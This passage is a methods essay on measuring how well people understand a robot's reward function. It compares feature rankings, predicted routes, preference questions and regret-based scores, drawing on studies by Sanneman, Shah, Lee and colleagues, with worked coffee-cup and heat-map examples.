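The preference study also had twelve participants. They first heard the four objectives of the coffee task and watched three good routes, then chose between pairs of simulated routes ten times for each of two tasks. In half of the conditions, the researchers told participants which feature the robot was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it. Separately, in half of the conditions, the robot started from a revised estimate that ignored what earlier teaching had suggested about the feature, so its questions concentrated on that feature. Each change improved the recovered reward compared with making neither change (p = 0.001 for naming the feature, p = 0.003 for the revised estimate), and both together improved it most.

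The survey's "understanding" scale measured whether people thought they understood the robot's questions, using statements such as "I understood what each query was trying to learn." Naming the feature raised these ratings (p = 0.026), although this would not be significant after the simplest correction for testing three scales (0.05/3, or about 0.017). The copying problem also applies here, because people who have just read that the robot is uncertain about its distance to the laptop can agree with the statement simply because they were told the answer. Naming the feature also made the choices feel easier (p = 0.002) and reduced workload, but people didn't feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn.

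The participants' choices don't reveal their beliefs about the robot either. A person who picks the route farther from the laptop shows what she wants, or what she was instructed to want. A simulated teacher had given the earlier demonstrations, so the participants couldn't be right or wrong about what the robot had learned from them.

A researcher could easily add a belief question to a study like this by asking people, after the last choice, to divide 100 points among the four features according to how much each one counts for the robot now. People couldn't copy the answer, because the robot had told them only which feature it was uncertain about, and a robot can be uncertain about a weight and still have roughly the right value. The researcher could score their answers against the robot's own estimate of the weights, which it updated after every choice. Scoring would be harder in the coffee-cup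 study, where learning from the same demonstrations gave different results each time, so the researchers repeated it 100 times and used the median performance. An answer key for that robot would have to average the weights over many repetitions, and if the order of two features changed between repetitions, it would be unfair to mark a participant wrong for reversing them.

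## Comparing the answers with people's predictions of what the robot will do

A person can rank the cup robot's features correctly and still fail to predict its route, or rank them wrongly and predict it every time. In theory, knowing what the robot values and predicting what it will do should go together. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves that a tester can check whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's either by reading the robot's weights or by asking which routes it prefers. But the proof assumes a perfectly rational robot and a reward that is a weighted sum of features the robot and the person share. People aren't perfectly rational, and a ranking contains less information than the weights.

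### Two routes and four people

Suppose the cup robot can take route P or route Q. Both keep the cup at its lowest and stay clear of the person, so they differ only in path length and closeness to the laptop. Ana believes the weights are 1.5 for the laptop, 1.2 for height, 1 for path and 0.5 for the person. Ben believes they are 3, 4, 1 and 0.5. The last three columns show the penalty for each route under the robot's weights and under the two beliefs:

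| Route | Path length | Closeness to laptop | Robot | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The robot takes Q. Ana ranks every feature in the right order and gets a feature ranking score of 1.00, but she predicts P. Ben ranks cup height above the laptop and scores 0.71, but he correctly predicts Q.

Compared with P, Q is 0.2 lower on closeness to the laptop and 0.4 higher on path length. The robot therefore takes Q if the weight on closeness to the laptop is more than twice the weight on path length. The true ratio is 4, Ben's is 3 and Ana's is 1.5. A correct ranking guarantees only that the ratio is above 1. Ben's mistake about cup height doesn't affect the choice here because the cup is at the same height on both routes.

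Rankings still help with predictions on average. Suppose people who know only the order are equally likely to hold any set of weights that fits it. Then 80% of them would predict Q, compared with 40% of people who share Ben's order and a third of people who know nothing about the order.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives an example of the same gap. A delivery robot loses 3 points for going through mud and 1 point for every step. It takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, because that loses fewer points than going through it. A person who watches this learns that mud loses the robot more points than a step does, which is the correct order. She may then expect the robot to take four extra steps when there is more mud in the way, but it drives straight through, because the detour would lose more points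 than the mud.

Carl knows the cup robot's weights exactly, but he has to judge from a drawing how close each route comes to the laptop. If he judges P's closeness to be 0.25 when it is 0.4, he calculates P's penalty as 1.2 and wrongly predicts P. If he has to draw the route himself, he may also fail to think of Q. A 5-by-5 grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, and few people will check them all. Lee and colleagues doubt that people can work out the best behaviour from numbers, especially when there are many features. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot's policy better when they see demonstrations as well as the numbers.

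Dina does not know what the reward is. The robot took the longer route in all the videos she watched, so she correctly predicts Q. Predicting the longer route would fail if that route reduced closeness to the laptop by only 0.1 and added 0.7 to the path, because the robot would then take the short route.

### Scoring a choice between routes

Sanneman and Shah score preference elicitation by the share of questions on which a person picks the best route. With two routes per question, a guess is right half the time, so the researcher needs to ask each person several questions. Someone who guesses on ten questions gets eight or more right about 5% of the time.

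The choice of routes matters as much as the number of questions. Sanneman and Shah planned to pick the routes whose answers would reveal the most about what a person believes. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) measures a question's difficulty by the share of a person's possible beliefs that would lead to the right answer. For example, someone might hold one of these five beliefs about the cup robot: the true weights, Ana's weights, Ben's weights, equal weights for everything, or a weight on the laptop alone. In the report's first example, where the robot chose the detour over the straight route, four of the five beliefs predict the detour. Only three predict Q over P. The question about P and Q is therefore harder, and it better separates people who know how large the weights are from people who don't.

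In Lee, Admoni and Simmons's user study, this measure of difficulty correlated well with people's performance and confidence. Difficulty also affected which teaching method worked better. When the researchers chose demonstrations to contradict what a learner probably expected, people did worse on the easy tests and better on the difficult ones. If the researchers had used only easy tests, they would have concluded that the method does harm.

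### Scoring a route that people produce

In a best demonstration task, researchers can count how many of people's routes are optimal, but a nearly optimal route then counts for no more than a terrible one. The best demonstration score measures how far short the person's route falls:

best demonstration score = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

Here ξ* is the best possible route, ξ_H is the person's route, ξ⁻ is the worst possible route, and R gives the reward of each under the robot's true weights. The numerator is called the regret.

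This is the version that Sanneman and colleagues used. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah had divided the regret by R(ξ*) alone, which breaks down when the best reward is negative. The cup robot's rewards are all negative. Suppose the robot could also take the straight route from the first example, and that the worst route has a value of 1 on every feature:

| Route the person produces | Reward | Score, 2021 version | Score, later version |
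|---|---|---|---|
| Q (the best) | −1.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P | −1.8 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Straight past the laptop | −4.05 | 2.89 | 0.57 |
| Worst possible | −7.5 | 5.36 | 0.00 |

In the 2021 version, worse routes get higher scores. A large enough bonus for reaching the destination would fix this by making the best reward positive, but the scores would then depend on the size of the bonus. The later version gives the same scores whatever the bonus.

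The later version has a different weakness. The worst possible route is so bad that almost any other route scores well. Ana's wrong prediction scores 0.93, and a straight line drawn without thinking scores 0.57. The scores are easier to interpret if the worst route is replaced with one that an uninformed person would draw. If the straight route counts as zero, P scores 0.85. Routes drawn by a group of people who haven't seen the robot would provide a better zero.

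A good score also holds only for the situations the researcher tested. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out the same limitation in a similar measure for robots, which compares the reward collected under learned weights with the best possible reward. Inaccurate weights can score well on this measure if they still lead to the best behaviour, but the result may not hold in other situations. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's simulations, a good result in one situation often failed to predict a good result in the next, which suggests testing each person in several situations.

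### Studies that relied on predictions

Some studies of reward understanding test people only on the robot's behaviour. In *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, Sandy Huang, David Held, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan (2019) showed people demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and then asked them to identify its best route. They chose the demonstrations in two ways, one assuming that people infer the reward exactly from what they see and the other that people infer it approximately. The test suits the purpose the same group gave in an earlier workshop paper, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, where they described understanding the reward as key to anticipating how a robot will act in a new situation.

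The 2019 experiment is the one that assumed participants knew the right features. Under that assumption, a participant who picks the wrong route must have the weights wrong or have misjudged the routes. But a participant who is missing a feature entirely could give the same answer.

Lee's thesis and the related studies also test how well people predict a robot's actions in new environments. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) tested people during the teaching and used their answers to decide which demonstrations to show next. This cut the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. The result is good evidence that better teaching improves prediction scores, but it doesn't show which beliefs about the reward changed.

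Researchers can learn more from predictions if people explain them. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, 39 people learned to predict what two simulated robots would do. One was a taxi that delivers packages while avoiding mud, and the other could save energy by riding a skateboard. The study replaced mud with yellow squares and recharge stations with green hexagons so that people couldn't rely on common sense about mud. During the teaching, 25 of the participants had to write down the reasons for their predictions, and two coders sorted the 363 explanations by type.

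Most of these people (15 of 25) mainly wrote about features and their costs, which suggests that they were working out the reward. Four mostly restated the task, three mostly commented on how confident or confused they were, and two mostly copied what they had seen in earlier demonstrations, as Dina does. One participant's explanations fitted none of these types. The people who reasoned about features generally predicted best, both right after the teaching and a day or so later. This gives some support to the idea that knowing the reward leads to good predictions, but the other groups are tiny, and as the thesis acknowledges, people who reason this way may simply be better at predicting. The participants also never had to rank the features, so we can't tell from the study whether good predictors had the right order.

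The same study shows why it is useful to measure regret as well as the share of optimal routes. In the test a day later, the share of optimal routes people gave did not differ significantly between the two robots (p = 0.202), but their regret was significantly lower for the taxi (p = 0.007). Part of this difference in regret could arise because the robots have different rewards, so a typical mistake may add more regret with one than with the other.

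Lee also compares demonstrations with direct explanations of the reward, and *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) covers both. A comparison that tests only prediction has the copying problem in reverse, because people who learned from demonstrations have seen the kind of answer they will have to give, while people who read the weights have not. A fair comparison also needs a ranking or weight question.

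### Feature alignment and policy alignment

To find out whether questions about a robot's reward measure the same thing as questions about what the robot will do, researchers can give both to the same people. In *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, Sanneman and Shah (2023) proposed four metrics of agreement between a person's reward and a robot's, including the feature ranking score and the best demonstration score. They tested the metrics in an experiment with human participants and ran a factor analysis on the results.

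Factor analysis is used to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. Each score has a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between the score and the factor. For example, if two scores have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and nothing else in common, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

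The analysis found two factors, which Sanneman calls feature alignment and policy alignment. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour is. The policy metrics had weaker loadings than the feature metrics. Sanneman and colleagues think this is because people answering the policy questions also have to turn the reward into a plan. If so, a policy score partly reflects planning skill, as Carl's mistakes do.

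The assessments measure two factors, which is a good reason not to add all the scores together. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed an overall score that weights their four assessments equally. Someone who scores 1.0 on the feature questions and 0.5 on the policy questions gets the same total as someone with the opposite scores, although the first person needs practice in planning and the second needs to learn the weights.

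The two factors may reflect the format of the questions rather than two kinds of knowledge. People answer the feature questions with names or numbers and the policy questions with routes, so people who are good at reading diagrams may do well on every policy question whatever they know about the robot. A researcher could check this by adding feature questions with picture answers and seeing whether they still group with the other feature questions.

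### Ranking and demonstration in the same experiment

Sanneman and colleagues posted a preprint of their heat-map experiments in October 2023 and published the paper at a conference in June 2024. Participants ranked features and also demonstrated routes. In the first experiment, each square of a 5-by-5 grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and people had to find the best route from a start square to a goal. On the "Manhattan" grid, the reward was highest on one square and fell by a third of a point with each step away from it. On the other grid, the rewards were random.

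The heat maps gave each region of the grid a single value. The researchers grouped the squares into regions by reward, column or row, at five levels of detail, which made 15 maps for each grid. They measured a map's inaccuracy by its distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts the rewards from the map.

Of the 51 people who took part, 45 passed the attention checks and completed their answers. Each person answered both questions for both grids, with one map for each. The second experiment used the same design with colours. Each of 122 colours had a reward that depended on how much blue it contained, either rising smoothly with the amount of blue or jumping up and down. People moved through a grid collecting coloured samples. The analysis included 45 of the 47 people who took part.

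These are the correlations between each score and distortion:

| Reward | Ranking score | Best demonstration score |
|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | not significant |
| Colours, jumping | −0.40 | not significant |

Ranking followed the quality of the maps more closely than demonstration did in all four cases, but the size of the gap is uncertain in three of them. A rough test that treats the two scores as coming from different people gives p = 0.10 for the random grid and p < 0.001 for the Manhattan grid. In the colour task, demonstration could have had a correlation of about −0.2 without reaching significance, and with 45 people that isn't reliably different from the −0.40 for ranking.

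Correlations show how closely a score follows distortion but not how much it changes. The lines that Sanneman and colleagues fitted to both grids together were

ranking score = 0.35 − 0.92 × distortion

best demonstration score = 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion

so at a distortion of 0.25, near the highest in the experiment, the lines give 0.12 for ranking and 0.47 for demonstration. With a perfect map, people demonstrated almost perfect routes, but their average ranking score was only 0.35. People who put a long list in random order average about a third, so these participants might seem to have learned nothing from a perfect map. That can't be right, since they used the same map to find the best route. Scores well below a third at high distortion suggest that ties or missing orderings lowered the ranking scores throughout. The rise and fall of the ranking scores is therefore informative, but their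 level isn't.

### Why demonstration followed the maps less closely

Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons for the weak results in the colour task. One is that some people found the best route by luck, even when their map gave them no useful information. The other is that people had to look up each sample's colour in a separate chart before they could plan a route, whereas the heat map in the grid task covered the same squares that people had to cross.

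Luck makes a score noisy, and noise weakens correlations. The researchers calculated distortion exactly, so only the noise in people's scores matters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that would show up again in another test. Suppose the true correlation is −0.9 and each person demonstrates one route, with a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would then be −0.64, close to the −0.68 and −0.63 in the grid task. With four routes per person, the reliability would rise to 0.8 and the correlation to −0.80. The value of 0.5 is a guess, but the calculation shows that luck alone could produce a gap this large. One demonstration is also a smaller test than a ranking, which contains many pairwise orderings.

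At zero distortion, the fitted line for demonstration is at 1.02 in the grid task and 0.73 in the colour task, although pilot studies had shown that people could solve both. The ranking lines start at almost the same level (0.35 and 0.34). Luck therefore doesn't explain why people with good maps did poorly. They seem to have ranked colours about as well as squares but had more trouble using colours to find a route, as they would if the task required a translation step. The comparison is rough, because the colour line is not statistically reliable and the two tasks have different best and worst routes.

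People may instead have copied their rankings from the explanation, since the ranking question repeats its form. The heat map and the value of each of its regions stayed on the screen during both questions, so people didn't have to remember the order. In the Manhattan grid, a correlation of −0.97 means that the map accounts for about 94% of the variation in the order of people's scores, which leaves almost no room for differences in how well people understood the reward. This suggests that the ranking score there measured how good the map was and hardly anything about the person.

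But the colour task shows that people didn't simply copy. The map and its values were on the screen there too, yet the correlations for ranking were only −0.47 and −0.40. Sanneman and colleagues think people may have had trouble telling similar colours apart. So repeating the form helps only when looking up the answer is easy. The rival reason also doesn't explain why demonstration worked in the grid task but not in the colour task, while translation explains this well.

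Even someone who reads the map perfectly would show a weaker link for demonstration, because a map can be inaccurate without changing which route looks best. Suppose one route crosses squares worth 0.8 and 0.6 and the other crosses squares worth 0.2 and 0. Three maps merge these squares in different ways:

| Map | Distortion | Ranking score | Best demonstration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 with 0.6; 0.2 with 0 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
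| 0.8 alone; the other three together | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 with 0.2; 0.6 with 0 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.50 on average |

Each merged square gets the average value of its group, and squares in the same group count as tied. The ranking score falls with every increase in distortion. The demonstration score stays perfect for the first two maps, which is correct because people with either map can always predict the robot's choice. It drops at the third map, which makes the routes look equally good, so people have to guess.

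An experiment could separate the rival reason from the others by varying the explanation as well as the question. Half the participants would see the cup robot's weights in a chart and the other half would watch videos of its routes. Everyone would then answer a ranking question and demonstrate some routes. If it matters that the question repeats the explanation's form, the chart group should do better at ranking and the video group better at demonstration. If demonstration is just a noisier test, both groups should show the same pattern. The experiment Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021 would allow this comparison because it includes both kinds of explanation and question, although none of their four hypotheses is about it.

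### Choosing a measure

Direct questions are better than predictions for finding out what is wrong with someone's beliefs. Ana's prediction of P shows only that she thinks the laptop's weight is less than twice that of path length. She might have the laptop's weight too low or the weight of path length too high, or she might be thinking of a feature that isn't on the list. The cup robot's teacher needs that kind of detail to decide what to demonstrate next.

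Predictions are better for finding out whether someone can anticipate the robot. A colleague who reaches across the table while the robot is moving needs to know where the arm will go, and her safety doesn't depend on whether she can name the features in its reward. The test scenes should resemble the ones she will face, including the awkward ones. If the laptop is usually in the middle of the table but sometimes at the edge, the test should include both positions.

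It's often worth using both measures, because the disagreements are informative:

| Ranking | Prediction | Likely reasons | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Knows the order but not the amounts; can't plan; copied the order from the explanation | Ask for weights, then make the prediction task easier step by step |
| Poor | Good | Scenes too easy; habit; took "cares about most" in another sense; uses a feature that isn't on the list | Test scenes where the suspected mistake would change the route |
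| Good | Good | Probably understands the reward, at least for scenes like these | Try a scene that involves a feature the others didn't |
| Poor | Poor | Missing features, or didn't understand the questions | Ask an open question about how the robot decides |

A score should count as "good" or "poor" by comparison with the scores of a group that hasn't seen the robot. Random rankings of four features average 0.37, and a straight line drawn without thought scores 0.57 as a demonstration. A ranking score of 0.50 is therefore better relative to its baseline than a best demonstration score of 0.57, even though it is lower.

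When someone ranks well but predicts badly, the researcher can make the prediction task easier in steps to find the cause. Suppose a participant draws P. The researcher then shows her P and Q and asks which one the robot would take. If she now picks Q, she can judge routes but didn't think of the best one. If she still picks P, the researcher writes the feature values next to each route. If that changes her mind, she had misjudged how close the routes come to the laptop, which is Carl's problem. If she still picks P, she probably has the weights wrong, like Ana.

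The researcher can then narrow down the weights with three more pairs of routes, without naming any features. In each pair, one route scores 0.1 lower on closeness to the laptop but is longer, by 0.2 in the first pair, 0.35 in the second and 0.5 in the third. People who choose the longer route think the laptop weighs more than 2, 3.5 or 5 times as much as path length, respectively. The robot takes the longer route in the first two pairs and the shorter one in the third. Ben would take the longer route only in the first pair, and Ana would never take it. These answers are trustworthy only if people can judge and compare the routes, so the feature values should be visible.

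When someone predicts well but ranks badly, the researcher needs a scene where the wrong ranking leads to the wrong route. Ben ranks cup height above the laptop, so the scene should force a choice between them. The scene with the blocked detour does this, because the robot lifts the cup over the laptop instead of passing low beside it. Under Ben's weights the penalty is 4.35 for lifting the cup and 3.85 for passing low, so by those weights it should pass low. If Ben correctly predicts that it will lift the cup, he may have misread the ranking question, and the researcher should ask him what he thought "cares about most" meant.
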